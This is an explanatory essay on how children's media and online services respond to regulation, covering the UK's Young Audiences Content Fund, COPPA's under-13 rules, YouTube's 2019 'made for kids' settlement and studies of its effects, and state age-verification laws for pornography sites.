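The government also tried paying for programmes through the Young Audiences Content Fund, a three-year pilot launched in April 2019 and run by the British Film Institute (BFI). The fund had £57 million to attract commercial public service channels back to making programmes for under-18s, according to Corvin, in *BFI's Young Audiences Content Fund*. That was about £19 million a year, more than six times what the three broadcasters had spent in 2014. According to Skwigly's *UK Government Scrap BFI Young Audiences Content Fund*, the fund could pay up to half of a programme's production budget if a UK public service broadcaster was attached to the project. Drama and factual programmes stood to gain most, since broadcasters otherwise had to pay nearly all of their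 cost.

The fund supported 61 new commissions and 160 development projects, according to BFI's *Final evaluation findings on the Young Audiences Content Fund*. BFI's *Young Audiences Content Fund* reports that the independent evaluation found the fund had encouraged additional investment and helped to fill the gaps identified in Ofcom's review. The number of commissions does not show how many of these programmes broadcasters would have made anyway, but the low spending before the fund began suggests that they would not have made most of them.

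The government announced the fund's closure in January 2022, before the final evaluation. A spokesperson said the pilot would end in March as intended, while Greg Childs of the Children's Media Foundation, a campaigning organisation, called the closure "tragic" (Kidscreen, *UK government shutters Young Audiences Content Fund*, 2022). The fund had made children's programmes cheaper to produce but did not oblige any channel to continue once the money stopped. Jackie Edwards, who had run it, blamed the loss of quotas and obligations for a decline of nearly 75 percent in public service provision for children since 2002, which she summarised as "no obligation = rapid decline in broadcaster investment" (Edwards, *The Young Audiences Content Fund*, 2023).

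New programmes also have to reach children, who increasingly watch online. In July 2025 Ofcom recommended that public service programmes be easy to find on YouTube, on fair commercial terms, and said this was particularly important for news and children's programmes.

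## The US children's privacy law and the websites that barred under-13s

COPPA, the US children's privacy law, regulates how websites serve children but does not require them to do so. A website that no longer found children worth serving could usually stop, as British commercial channels could after 2003. The FTC's detailed rule under the act took effect on 21 April 2000, and by then several sites had already deleted children's accounts or were about to. The act stops applying at age 13, which became the usual minimum age on social media.

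### What the law requires

COPPA covers a general-audience service only when it has actual knowledge that a user is a child, so it matters whether a service counts as directed to children. The FTC considers the service's subject, music, cartoon characters and advertising, along with evidence about its audience, as Rijo explains in *Explaining COPPA* (2026). A service directed to children cannot escape its duties by barring them in its terms of service, according to the FTC's *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide*. This holds even for a "mixed-audience" service, which is directed to children but does not have them as its main audience.

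| Service | Users it must treat as children | May it bar under-13s? |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for children | Everyone | No |
| Mixed audience | Those who identify as under 13 | No |
| General audience | Those it actually knows are under 13 | Yes |

A covered service must notify a parent and get the parent's "verifiable" consent before collecting a child's information. Consent is verifiable if the method used to get it is reasonably likely to reach the actual parent. The parent can consent by returning a signed form, making a card payment, speaking to trained staff by telephone or video, or submitting an identity document. If the service does not share the information with others, an e-mail from the parent with a second confirming step is enough. Afterwards the parent can inspect the information, have it deleted and forbid further collection.

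Personal information includes names, photographs and recordings of a child's voice. Since 2013 it has also included cookies and other identifiers that track a user across websites. Without a parent's consent, a service can use these identifiers to run the site and to show advertisements that match the page, but not to target advertisements based on a child's past behaviour. A free service funded by targeted advertising therefore earns less from a user it knows is a child than from an adult.

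Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC has sought no penalty in some cases and millions of dollars in others, and its 2019 settlement with YouTube was a record at the time.

### Why a minimum age of 13 is cheap

Suppose a general-audience service sets a minimum age of 13 and asks new users for their birth date. A younger child who answers truthfully cannot join, so the service needs no parent's consent. If the child gives a false date and joins, the service may lawfully rely on that date. It then collects the child's data and sells advertising on the same terms as for an older user. It must obtain a parent's consent or delete the information only if it later learns the child's real age.

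The FTC has tried to discourage children from lying about their age. Its staff advise services to let users enter any birth date, to avoid announcing that under-13s cannot join, and to use a cookie that stops a rejected child from going back and entering an earlier birth year. The staff do not require services to verify the date.

The service also has some reason not to look closely at what its users write. If a child mentions her age in a forum and nobody at the company sees it, the company may not have actual knowledge of her age. A moderator who reads the post, even to protect children, could give the company that knowledge and bring it under COPPA.

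Websites that asked for users' ages and ignored the answers risked a large penalty. Xanga, a general-audience social network, collected birth dates but let users who indicated that they were under 13 join without their parents' consent. In 2006 it paid a $1 million civil penalty, more than the total of a little over $800,000 from the FTC's other ten civil penalty cases up to early 2007.

### The withdrawals of 2000

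eCrush, which told teenagers when an attraction was mutual, decided to delete the accounts of all its users under 13. The Washington Times (2000) put their number at about 20,000 out of 350,000. Bolt, a portal for teenagers, went further than the law required and barred under-15s, losing about 50,000 of its 2.25 million users. Larger companies made similar cuts. NBCi cancelled children's e-mail accounts, and Excite@Home deleted under-13s' personal data and shut them out of e-mail and chat, according to Internet News' *Web Sites Coping With COPPA*. America Online deleted under-13s' profiles but encouraged families to open accounts with parental controls.

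Other companies kept their young users. E-Commerce Times' *FTC Child Privacy Rules Take Effect* (2000) reported that Hotmail and Yahoo let children stay if a parent registered a credit card. Disney's Go.com required a card before children could use e-mail or chat. *First U.S. Online Privacy Law Goes Live* (Fusco, 2000) gave estimated compliance costs of about $100,000 for FreeZone (a portal for 8- to 14-year-olds that already asked for parental consent), $200,000 for the teenage site Alloy, and up to $500,000 for Disney.

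The companies' responses mostly fit their interests. Under-13s made up about 6 percent of eCrush's users on the higher count, and Bolt excluded about 2 percent of its users, so neither company lost many users. Disney could hardly exclude children from its website. Hotmail and Yahoo are harder to explain this way, since they had general audiences but still obtained consent.

Some withdrawals may have come from misunderstanding the rule. McCullagh (2000) reported in *U.S. COPPA privacy law hurts children, censors web sites* that the British owner of *Thomas the Tank Engine* had stopped sending e-mail bulletins to the programme's fans, saying it did not have the staff or money to obtain parental consent. But the rule exempted newsletters from the consent requirement if the company notified parents and let them opt out. The company would still have had the extra work of collecting a parent's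 e-mail address for every young subscriber.

McCullagh, a critic of the law, also blamed COPPA when the search company AltaVista closed its chat rooms, message boards and free e-mail to everyone in February 2001. An advertising industry watchdog had found that the company was breaching COPPA or the watchdog's own guidelines. However, many internet companies were cutting free services at the time because the dot-com boom had ended, so COPPA may have been only one reason for the closures.

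People in the industry expected children to get around the new age limits. Bolt's chief executive said anyone who wanted to lie about their age would find a way. Jennifer Widstrom of EmailAbuse.org, a consumer website, predicted that many children would "magically have their thirteenth birthdays today".

### The FTC's review

Congress had told the FTC to examine, within five years, whether the rule was reducing the number of children's websites or children's access to information. The FTC's *Implementing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act* (2007) concluded that the rule did not appear to have done either. Its evidence was 116 public comments, the staff's experience and a look at the 20 websites with the highest proportion of visitors aged 2 to 12. One commenter thought the rule might have contributed to some small sites closing in 2000, but agreed that many entertaining sites remained.

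This evidence was a poor test of what children had lost. The FTC did not count children's sites before and after the rule, and a list of popular sites in 2006 could not include sites that had already closed. More importantly, Congress had asked about sites directed to children, but most of the accounts deleted in 2000 were on services for teenagers or the general public. The FTC did acknowledge concern about young children visiting social networks not meant for them, and it acknowledged that no available technology could reliably check their ages.

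The review is better evidence that children's sites had been redesigned. Operators of major children's sites said they had found ways to offer interactive features while collecting little or no personal information, and FTC staff saw the same on many of the most popular sites. These sites could not lawfully bar children and their business depended on them, whereas general-audience services could bar children and had less reason to keep them.

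### Parents who helped their children join Facebook

Facebook barred under-13s and rejected anyone who entered a birth date that put them below that age. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said COPPA was the only reason for the ban. For *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (2011), boyd, Hargittai and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents in July 2011, each with a child aged 10 to 14 at home. They asked whether the child had an account, when the child had joined, whether the parent had known or helped, and what the parent thought of age limits.

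The parents reported that 19 percent of 10-year-olds, 32 percent of 11-year-olds and 55 percent of 12-year-olds had a Facebook account. Among parents who knew that their child had joined before 13, 68 percent had helped to create the account. Most of these parents who helped knew that Facebook had a minimum age. Of all the parents, 78 percent could think of circumstances in which they would let an underage child join a service, most often for school or to keep in touch with family.

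Many parents misunderstood the age limit. Only 53 percent believed that Facebook had one, and about a third of those thought it was just a recommendation. When asked why the limit existed, parents mentioned adult content, bullying and dangerous strangers, and only two mentioned privacy. They seem to have read it as a judgement about maturity, but COPPA regulates data collection, and the FTC says the act was not designed to keep children away from unsuitable content.

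boyd and colleagues concluded that COPPA had undermined its own aim of giving parents control. A parent who wanted a 12-year-old on Facebook could not consent openly and could only help the child lie. The survey supports this account of parents' behaviour, though it relied on an online panel that people had chosen to join, and it could not show what Facebook would have offered children without COPPA. Nor did most parents want to abolish age limits. Some 89 percent thought Facebook should have one, and the age they suggested averaged almost 15.

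Even a nominal ban seems to have kept some children out. In a Pew Research Center survey, 45 percent of online 12-year-olds used a social network, compared with 82 percent of online 13-year-olds. European researchers found that use by under-13s was generally higher in countries where the leading network had no age limit. Even so, Consumer Reports estimated in 2011 that 7.5 million American under-13s had used Facebook in the past year.

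Underage use continues. In 2026 the FTC cited a survey, published in 2025 by the charity Common Sense Media, which found that even children aged eight and under were visiting social media platforms.

### What a false age does

A child who lies about her age gets less protection than one the service knowingly admits, and the effect can last for years. Suppose a 10-year-old enters a birth date that makes her 13. Until she turns 13, the service collects her data without the notice and consent that COPPA would require. When she turns 15, her account lists her as 18, so she loses any protections for teenagers three years early.

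Families had little incentive to correct a child's false age on Facebook. If someone reported a child's account and the company could reasonably verify that the child was under 13, it deleted the account. If a parent had reported the child's real age, the child would have lost her messages and contacts, and Facebook had no supervised version she could move to.

Services can now detect some false ages on their own. According to Rijo, Google began using machine learning to estimate users' ages in the United States in July 2025, and turns off personalised advertising for accounts that appear to belong to minors.

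### The case for the law

COPPA's defenders can point to the practices it was meant to stop. Before the law, one online game told children that to play they had to say whether they had received stocks or bonds for Christmas and what they were worth. A year after the law took effect, the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, found that websites were collecting significantly less data about children. boyd and colleagues accepted that finding and also credited the law with stopping some of the worst practices.

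The law also created safe-harbour schemes, in which an industry body writes its own rules and the FTC approves them. Members that follow the rules are generally overseen by that body instead of being investigated by the FTC. The FTC had approved two schemes by the time it announced its first civil penalties in April 2001, according to Holland & Knight's *COPPA Turns One* (2001). A scheme can help a small company keep serving children, because the company does not have to interpret the FTC's rule alone.

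When the FTC reviewed its rule again in 2019, the attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported it, as did Lego. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2024) also records the opposing view of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, that the rule had unclear benefits and real costs for makers of family-friendly content.

Parents have a real choice when a service admits children, as Yahoo did in 2000. COPPA could extend that choice by covering any service with many child users, whether or not the service knows they are children. PRIVO, which runs a safe-harbour scheme, proposed this during the review. The Association of National Advertisers replied that companies would then avoid making anything that might attract children. The FTC had considered a similar test before its 2013 amendments but dropped it after commenters warned that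 it could lead to age checks across the internet.

### New rules on age checks

The FTC adopted its latest amendments in January 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. A service now needs separate parental consent before it shares a child's data with third parties such as advertisers, unless the service cannot work without sharing it. This gives parents more control, but it also makes users known to be children less profitable, which gives general-audience services another reason to exclude them.

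The amendments did little to reduce services' incentive to avoid learning users' ages. Some commenters wanted mixed-audience services to do more than accept the age that a user typed in. In *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the FTC declined to require this, citing a lack of evidence about the benefits and burdens. It also declined to let services collect photographs for estimating age without a parent's consent, so a company could breach the rule by scanning a child's face to check her age. According to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Adopts Amended Children's Online Protection Act Rule*, one commissioner who voted for the amendments said that a future Commission might need to clarify an exception for age checks.

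The FTC addressed this problem in a policy statement on age checks on 25 February 2026 (Cooley, *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification*, 2026). It promised not to take enforcement action against general or mixed-audience services over information collected for age checks if they use it only to determine age, delete it promptly, keep it secure, tell parents and children about it, and choose a method likely to be reasonably accurate. The promise does not cover services mainly for children, which must treat every user as a child anyway. The FTC can withdraw the promise at any time, but said it intended to review the COPPA rule itself.

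IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices* quoted an executive at Yoti, which sells age checks, who wrote that 2026 might be the year "the 'actual knowledge' paradox begins to unwind" if the FTC made this position part of its rule. So far the FTC has removed the legal risk of checking ages, so a service can comply with a state law that requires checks without fear of an FTC case over the check itself. But if the check identifies an 11-year-old, the service may still find it cheaper to delete her account than to contact her parents, and the check would then enforce a ban on under-13s that had been only nominal.

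## YouTube's 2019 privacy settlement and the supply of children's videos

YouTube, Google's video service, nominally barred children under 13. They could not open a Google account, but anyone could watch without one, and in a 2019 survey 76 percent of American children aged 8 to 12 watched YouTube. COPPA's actual-knowledge standard made it hard to hold YouTube responsible for these children, so in 2019 the FTC based its case on the videos rather than the viewers. A channel of nursery rhymes is directed to children whatever site it appears on, and the FTC argued that YouTube knew which channels were for children.

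### The allegation and the penalty

The case followed a 2018 complaint by a coalition of advocacy groups led by the Center for Digital Democracy and the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (now Fairplay). According to Fairplay's *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids*, the groups named only channels obviously for children, such as ChuChuTV Nursery Rhymes, and asked the FTC to investigate YouTube rather than the people who ran the channels.

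On 4 September 2019 the FTC announced that Google and YouTube would pay $170 million to settle allegations by the FTC and New York's attorney general that YouTube had used cookies and similar identifiers to target advertisements at viewers of children's channels without their parents' consent. The FTC would receive $136 million and New York $34 million (Collins, *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy*). The FTC's previous record under COPPA was $5.7 million, paid by the video app Musical.ly, which had become TikTok.

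The best evidence of what YouTube knew came from its own sales presentations. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, YouTube had told toy companies that it was the new "Saturday Morning Cartoons" and the website children visited most, while telling the companies that supplied its videos that it had no users under 13. Some channel owners had also told YouTube that their videos were for children. Even so, the FTC acknowledged that in court it would have had to prove YouTube's knowledge separately for each channel. The settlement made future proof much easier by requiring YouTube to set up a system for channels to declare which of their videos are for children.

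### The "made for kids" label

From January 2020, creators (the people and companies that run channels) had to label a video or a whole channel "made for kids" if it was directed to children. YouTube said it would treat everyone who watched such a video as a child, regardless of age, a redesign that gave adults the protected version too.

Videos labelled as made for children lost personalised advertising, though advertisers could still target a topic or a particular channel. The videos also lost comments, notifications of new uploads, live chat, and the end screens that creators use to promote their other videos. Viewers could no longer save them to playlists. The change applied worldwide, to old videos as well as new ones. YouTube had already turned off comments on many children's videos in 2019 to stop predatory remarks.

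YouTube may have gone further than the law required. COPPA's exception for identifiers needed to run a site can also cover personalising content, if the service does not build a profile of a particular person. Two FTC commissioners thought that YouTube's use of viewing data for recommendations fell within this exception. A third, Rohit Chopra, thought the penalty should have reflected the value of that data. This disagreement gave a cautious company reason to remove more than it had to. YouTube also volunteered to use software to find children's videos that creators had not labelled.

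Creators took no part in the settlement, but it exposed them to penalties too. The FTC's chairman and another commissioner wrote that they considered each channel an "operator" under COPPA and strictly liable for violations. The maximum penalty was $42,530 per violation, though the FTC told channel owners it would weigh their finances and whether a penalty would put them out of business.

Creators could not always tell whether a video needed the label. Collins gives the example of a David Attenborough film about sharks, which is suitable for children but not directed to them. The maker of The Happy Scientist, a series of science videos, asked an FTC official how the law classified the series and reports that the official eventually stopped replying. A creator who was unsure could apply the label and lose revenue, or leave it off and risk a fine.

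### What happened to children's channels

Creators expected the loss of personalised advertising to hurt them most. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *COPPAcalypse* that some channels switched off personalised advertising as an experiment in late 2019 and saw their advertising revenue fall by 60 to 90 percent. One creator who shared data with them saw advertising prices fall by 73 percent after the change. With that fall, a video that used to earn $1,000 would earn $270, so it would still be worth making if it cost $200 but not if it cost $400.

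To measure the settlement's effect, Johnson and colleagues collected data on 1.8 million videos that 5,066 popular American channels released between July 2018 and December 2020. Before the settlement, 697 of these channels released only children's videos, 597 released a mixture and 3,772 released no children's videos. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If children's channels went from 100 videos to 90 while the others went from 100 to 110, the estimated effect would be a loss of 20 videos.

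The figures below for children's channels come from the final version of *COPPAcalypse* in the journal *Management Science*, and those for mixed channels come from the 2024 draft.

| Outcome | Children's channels | Mixed channels |
|---|---|---|
| Videos released | −18% | −16% |
| Original share of videos | −9% | No clear change |
| Share of videos with manual captions | −28% | No clear change |
| Viewers' ratings | −9% | No clear change |
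| Views | −20% | −13% |

Earlier drafts give different figures. In 2023 the Program on Economics & Privacy's *New Publication* (2023) announced a 13 percent fall in videos and a 22 percent fall in views. Most of the difference seems to come from arithmetic, not from new data. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

ln(v + 1) = channel effect + week effect + bS

where v is the number of videos a channel releases in a week, and S is 1 for a children's channel from January 2020 onwards and 0 otherwise. (The full equation also has terms for mixed channels and for the months between the announcement and the change.) They found that b was −0.129, which looks like a fall of 13 percent. But suppose a channel would otherwise have released two videos a week. Then v + 1 falls from 3 to about 2.64, so v falls from 2 to 1.64, or by 18 percent. For views, b was −0.222, which converts to a fall of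 20 percent. The later drafts made these conversions.

Even an 18 percent fall in output is small if advertising prices really fell by about 70 percent. Some creators had other income from merchandise, sponsors, subscriptions or YouTube Kids, a separate app that had never carried personalised advertising. Others kept up their schedules by reusing old material. A channel of children's songs, for example, can release a compilation of songs it has already published. If 18 percent fewer videos appeared and the share that was original fell by 9 percent, the number of original videos fell by about a quarter.

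### Who left and who stayed

The mixed channels moved away from children's videos most readily. The share of their videos made for children fell by 9.5 percentage points, from about 32 percent before the announcement. In 2020, 36 percent of the mixed channels released no children's videos but kept releasing other videos. Their position was much like ITV's when it replaced children's programmes with something more profitable.

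A channel that makes only nursery rhymes cannot easily find an adult audience, and only 2 percent of the children's channels switched entirely to other videos. Far more, about 17.5 percent, released nothing in 2020, compared with about 5 percent of the mixed channels and of those that had never made children's videos. Some of the children's channels would have stopped anyway, but the gap is large.

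Output and views fell most among small channels. Johnson and colleagues divided the channels into four equal groups by number of subscribers. In the group with the fewest subscribers, children's channels released 24 percent fewer videos and their views fell by 36 percent. In the group with the most, output fell by 11 percent and views did not measurably change. Children's viewing therefore became more concentrated on channels that were already popular.

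This also means the total time viewers spent on children's videos probably fell by much less than 20 percent. That figure describes the effect on a typical channel, so a channel with a few thousand viewers counts as much as one with tens of millions.

### How reliable the estimates are

The study cannot separate the effect of losing advertising revenue from that of losing features, because YouTube removed both on the same day. Creators mostly blamed the lost revenue. However, lower advertising prices alone do not explain why small channels lost viewers so much faster than they cut their output. Notifications and playlists help viewers return to a channel they like, and according to the 2024 draft, YouTube also rebuilt its search and recommendations for these videos to work without personal data. Without the earlier features, viewers may have turned to famous channels. If so, YouTube could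 have limited the damage by keeping whatever features the law allowed.

The settlement may also have affected the channels without children's videos. Some advertisers may have moved their money to these channels, leading them to make more videos than they otherwise would have. The comparison would then exaggerate the losses on children's channels. To check this, the researchers compared the children's channels only with their own output a year earlier. The estimate hardly changed (−0.131 instead of −0.129). For mixed channels, the same check gave an effect on output less than half as large, so the 16 percent in the table is less certain. Their output had already been gradually falling before the settlement.

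Other flaws would make the estimates too small. The researchers chose channels from a list of the 100,000 most popular in June 2021, which left out any that the settlement had already ruined. They also could not count channels that people would have started without the new rules. Children stuck at home during the pandemic, from March 2020, probably watched more videos than they otherwise would have, which further complicates the estimates. The loss of views also shrank in the autumn of 2020, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

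Boston University's Digital Business Institute, a University of Pennsylvania initiative on digital services, and George Mason University's Program on Economics & Privacy funded the study. Cooper, one of the four researchers, teaches at George Mason. YouTube's programme for researchers helped with the data. The central result also holds in a much larger sample of 73,354 channels from all countries and subjects.

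### Educational channels and children's games

Tobias Kircher and Jens Foerderer, of the Technical University of Munich, studied the same settlement using 1,676 educational channels from several English-speaking countries. According to Johnson and colleagues' summary of the results, uploads fell by 9.6 percent and the share of videos made for children fell by 12.8 percentage points. Educational channels thus seem to have cut uploads less than the channels in the larger study, but to have shifted further away from making children's videos.

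The two studies conflict on small channels. Kircher and Foerderer found that the least popular children's channels gained subscribers while the others lost them, and that subscriptions rose overall. Johnson and colleagues found that new subscriptions fell by 46 percent for the smallest children's channels and hardly at all for the largest. A likely reason is that Kircher and Foerderer left out channels that had closed. Small channels that survived may well have gained viewers from those that closed, but a study of survivors alone misses the closed channels' losses.

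Google introduced a similar rule for mobile games in May 2019, after another complaint from the same campaigners. The rule banned targeted advertising in children's apps on Google Play, its store for Android phones, from that September. Unlike COPPA, it made no exception for parental consent.

Kircher and Foerderer (2024), in *Ban Targeted Advertising*, compared games rated suitable from age 10, which they treated as subject to the ban, with games rated suitable from age 13, which they treated as exempt. They matched 2,917 games in each group by type, popularity, price, age and file size, and followed them from June 2018 to March 2020. Before the ban, a game had a 4.8 percent chance of receiving new features in any month. The ban lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, or about a sixth. In comparisons with four other groups of games, the fall ranged from 10 to 33 percent.

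Games subject to the ban were also 11 percent more likely to disappear from the store. Developers with both affected and unaffected games updated the affected ones less often and the others more often, much as mixed channels turned to videos for older viewers. Young companies and those that made only children's games cut back most. Among affected games, only those in roughly the top tenth for ratings or popularity received more updates than before, perhaps because they had fewer competitors or could charge players instead.

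Kircher and Foerderer found that affected developers were 36 percent less likely to release a new game in a given month, and calculated that the ban reduced the number of new children's games in the store by 65,712 a year. That total is their largest estimate and their least certain, because they applied a result from 198 affected developers and 198 others to all 54,038 developers of children's games. The age ratings are also an imperfect guide to which games the ban covered, since a game rated suitable for a 10-year-old may not have been designed for 10-year-olds. This probably blurs the difference between the groups and understates the effects.

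### Whether children were worse off

Fairplay disputed that fewer videos would harm children. It argued that YouTube's business had always depended on quantity, and that children would still have more to watch than at any other time in history. It said children need a limited amount of good, ad-free material made with help from child development experts. Fairplay sympathised with creators but blamed Google for their losses, because Google had built their incomes on advertising that broke the law.

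The argument about lawbreaking has some merit. Johnson and colleagues measured the fall from a level of output that unlawful advertising had helped pay for, so there is no reason to treat that level as the right one. But this shows only that creators had no right to the old revenue. Children may still have lost videos that were good for them, and those videos would need another source of funding.

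Fairplay had asked for a $100 million fund, paid for by Google, for children's media without advertising. The settlement did not include the fund, but Google said it would set aside the same amount for children's content. Fairplay complained that the company had not said how or when it would spend the money. It also urged Google to give creators of high-quality children's videos more than the 55 percent of advertising revenue they received.

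The available evidence weakly suggests that the videos that disappeared were not the worst ones, which somewhat weakens Fairplay's case. Educational channels cut their output by about as much as the rest. Creators also wrote fewer captions by hand, and YouTube's automatic captions could get as many as three or four words in ten wrong. Accurate captions matter to deaf children and can help others learn to read.

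However, nobody watched the videos to judge what they taught, although researchers had done this for American television. A channel in YouTube's education category does not necessarily teach anything. Johnson and colleagues counted a video as original if less than half of its transcript repeated the channel's earlier videos. But small children often enjoy repetition, and a compilation may have been a convenient replacement for the playlists that YouTube had removed. Ratings were measured by likes per view, which can fall when viewers find videos that suit them less well, even if the videos are as good as before.

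The settlement was mainly meant to protect children's privacy, but neither study estimates the value of that protection. A very large number of children must have gained some privacy, because in January 2020 more than 170,000 channels made only children's videos, and those videos had 2.6 trillion views. Johnson and colleagues thought children's privacy was probably very valuable to society, but they were unsure how much children gained from a ban on identifiers that track a device.

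The games provide direct evidence that data collection fell. After Google's ban, fewer of the affected games asked for access to the identifier used in targeted advertising, and fewer connected to advertising networks that Google had not approved. Google also removed three games with a combined 20 million downloads for collecting children's personal data. *Ban Targeted Advertising* counts any game that left the store as abandoned, even if Google removed it for breaking the rules, so some of the measured loss was the ban working as intended.

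It is harder to say what children did instead of watching the missing videos. Some may have played outside. In experiments, adults who lost access to YouTube and similar apps spent much of the freed time on other apps, and children may do the same. A child might also have stayed on YouTube and switched to videos without the label, such as a teenager's commentary on a computer game. YouTube treats viewers of those videos as old enough for personalised advertising and open comments, so a child who switched would have lost the protection the settlement was meant to provide.

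### Disney and the wrong label

Creators could also avoid the restrictions by continuing to make children's videos without labelling them as such. In September 2025 the US government accused Disney of failing to label some of its videos correctly, and the company agreed to pay $10 million. The videos featured films such as *Frozen*, *Toy Story* and *Coco*, according to the Daily Journal.

Brandenburg (2025) explains in *FTC Puts Content Creators On Notice In $10 Million COPPA Settlement* that Disney's policy was to choose one label for each channel instead of checking each video. The policy covered more than 1,250 channels. When Disney put a children's video on a channel marked as not for kids, the video took the channel's label, and YouTube then collected viewers' data and showed them targeted advertisements. The FTC added that children who watched these videos could see unrestricted public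 comments, and that YouTube could automatically play them a video not meant for children next.

These allegations describe a careless policy rather than a deliberate plan to keep the advertising revenue. But the mislabeling was profitable, so Disney had little financial reason to look for it. In June 2020, YouTube told Disney that it had corrected the labels on more than 300 videos, but the FTC alleged that Disney kept its policy. Like nominal exclusion, a wrong label lets a provider keep earning money from children it says it does not serve.

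Johnson and colleagues used YouTube's labels to identify children's videos when they estimated how far mixed channels, such as Disney, turned away from children. A video with the wrong label both before and after January 2020 would not distort their estimate. But they warned that if creators became more reluctant to label borderline videos as children's videos once the label cost them money, some of the apparent shift would reflect different labeling rather than different videos. They also pointed out that a creator could escape the restrictions by aiming a video at 13-year-olds instead of 12-year-olds, which would make little difference to most of the children watching.

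Tubefilter's *Disney fined $10 million for failing to label YouTube videos* (2025) reports that some creators of videos about toys, computer games and animation say YouTube has wrongly restricted videos meant for older viewers. Stricter software would catch more unlabelled children's videos, but would probably also restrict more videos meant for older viewers.

A federal judge approved the Disney settlement in December 2025, according to the FTC. Fairplay (2025) welcomed the case as a result of its original complaint. Disney must now review each video it uploads to YouTube and decide whether it needs the label. This duty ends if YouTube starts determining the age or age range of all its users, or stops letting creators use the label. With reliable age checks, YouTube could protect a 10-year-old who watches a video meant for adults, and show personalised advertisements to a parent who watches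 a cartoon. Creators would recover some of the revenue they lost in 2020, but every viewer would have to give YouTube some evidence of their age.

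## Age-verification laws and the sites that left instead of complying

Providers in the earlier cases usually excluded minors to avoid a duty, but pornography sites have a duty to exclude them. Since 2023, more than half of US states have required these sites to verify that every visitor is an adult, so a button marked "I am over 18" is no longer enough. A site can check everyone's age, block the whole state or ignore the law. Checking ages drives away adults who do not want to identify themselves, and blocking the state shuts out every adult there along with the minors.

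### What the state laws require

Louisiana's law took effect on 1 January 2023 and covers commercial websites where more than a third of the content is pornographic. A site must verify age from a digital identity card, another government document, or records such as those for a mortgage or a job. At first only private individuals could enforce the law, by suing for damages. Since August 2023 the state's attorney general has also been able to seek fines of $5,000 a day, or $10,000 for a knowing violation, if a site does not correct the problem within 30 days.

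Utah, Mississippi, Virginia, Arkansas and Texas followed later in 2023. *State laws for adult content* (2026), from the Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell age checks, lists 27 states as of September. The privacy website State of Surveillance rechecked the list on 23 November and found no change (*Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State (2026)*). West Virginia and Iowa joined in the summer of 2026, while a veto stopped Wisconsin's bill.

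Most states use Louisiana's threshold of about a third of a site's content, so a social network can carry a great deal of pornography without being covered. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, argues in *Frequently Asked Questions About Age Verification* (2026) that the laws therefore miss the places where children are most likely to see pornography by accident. It also warns that defending a single lawsuit can cost six figures, enough to ruin a small company. In Tennessee, a violation is a felony.

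### The Supreme Court's decision in Paxton

The Free Speech Coalition challenged the Texas law and had some reason to expect to win. In 2004 the Supreme Court had held that a federal law against online material harmful to minors was probably unconstitutional. The Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Filtering software on a family's computer looked less restrictive than age checks, and possibly more effective.

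On 27 June 2025, the Court upheld the Texas law 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. States may forbid minors to see material that is obscene for them, and the majority reasoned that a law requiring age checks for this purpose burdens adults only incidentally. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that a law not be substantially broader than necessary to serve an important interest, so Texas did not have to show that filters would work less well.

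Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, called the law a direct regulation of speech that adults have a right to see. An adult would have to reveal personal details and viewing habits to a website that might sell them or lose them to hackers. She thought the law might well survive strict scrutiny, but she wanted Texas to have to prove that it did.

The ruling does not settle whether states can require age checks for other kinds of speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that obscenity is the only category of speech for which the Court has let legislatures set different limits for adults and minors. In 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors.

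### Why Pornhub left most states

Pornhub's owner, Aylo, complied in Louisiana, where the state's digital identity system can confirm to a website that a visitor is over 18 without identifying them. By March 2025, Aylo had blocked all users in every other state that had passed an age-verification law except Georgia, whose law had not yet taken effect (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*). It stayed in Texas while the law was suspended by the courts and left once the law came into force. It also left Missouri because of the attorney general's rules, months before a statute replaced them in August 2026 (Kellogg, 2026, *Age verification law for porn sites now in effect in Missouri*).

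Aylo argues that age checks on each website endanger users' privacy and send people to sites that ignore the law. It wants phones and computers to verify users' ages instead. In August 2026, it urged Florida to replace its website checks with device-level controls (Yee, 2026, *Pornhub says DeSantis' porn crackdown is backfiring*). Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, rejected a similar appeal and said her office would increase its scrutiny (Mckendry, 2026, *Murrill*).

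The company also has commercial reasons to leave. Sites that introduced checks have reported losing 80 percent or more of their traffic. Suppose a site earns 10 a year from adults in one state. If age checks reduce that income by 80 percent and cost 3 a year, the site loses 1 a year by complying and nothing by leaving. If it ignores the law, it earns 10 minus the expected penalty, which may be small for a company abroad. XVideos, Pornhub's largest rival, is based in the Czech Republic and stayed open without checks in all the states that Lang and colleagues examined.

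Device-level checks would suit Aylo because they would put less of the cost on its own sites and could also apply to its rivals. Its withdrawals also put pressure on legislators. In many of the states it has left, Aylo asks the people it blocks to contact their representatives.

### What people searched for instead

Lang and colleagues used Google Trends, which reports how common a search is in each state relative to its peak. They compared states that had passed a law with a synthetic control, a combination of states without a law fitted to match the pattern of searches before the law. Comparing Texas directly with California could have been misleading, because searches in the two states might have been moving differently anyway. If searches for Pornhub fell to 30 in the states with a law but stayed at 60 in the synthetic control, the estimated effect would be a 50 percent fall.

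The researchers pre-registered the study, meaning that they recorded their predictions and main method in advance, though they later documented some changes. They estimated these effects over the three months after the laws took effect:

| Search | Change |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's connection through a computer elsewhere, so someone in Texas can appear to be in California. This gets around a statewide block and can also avoid an age check.

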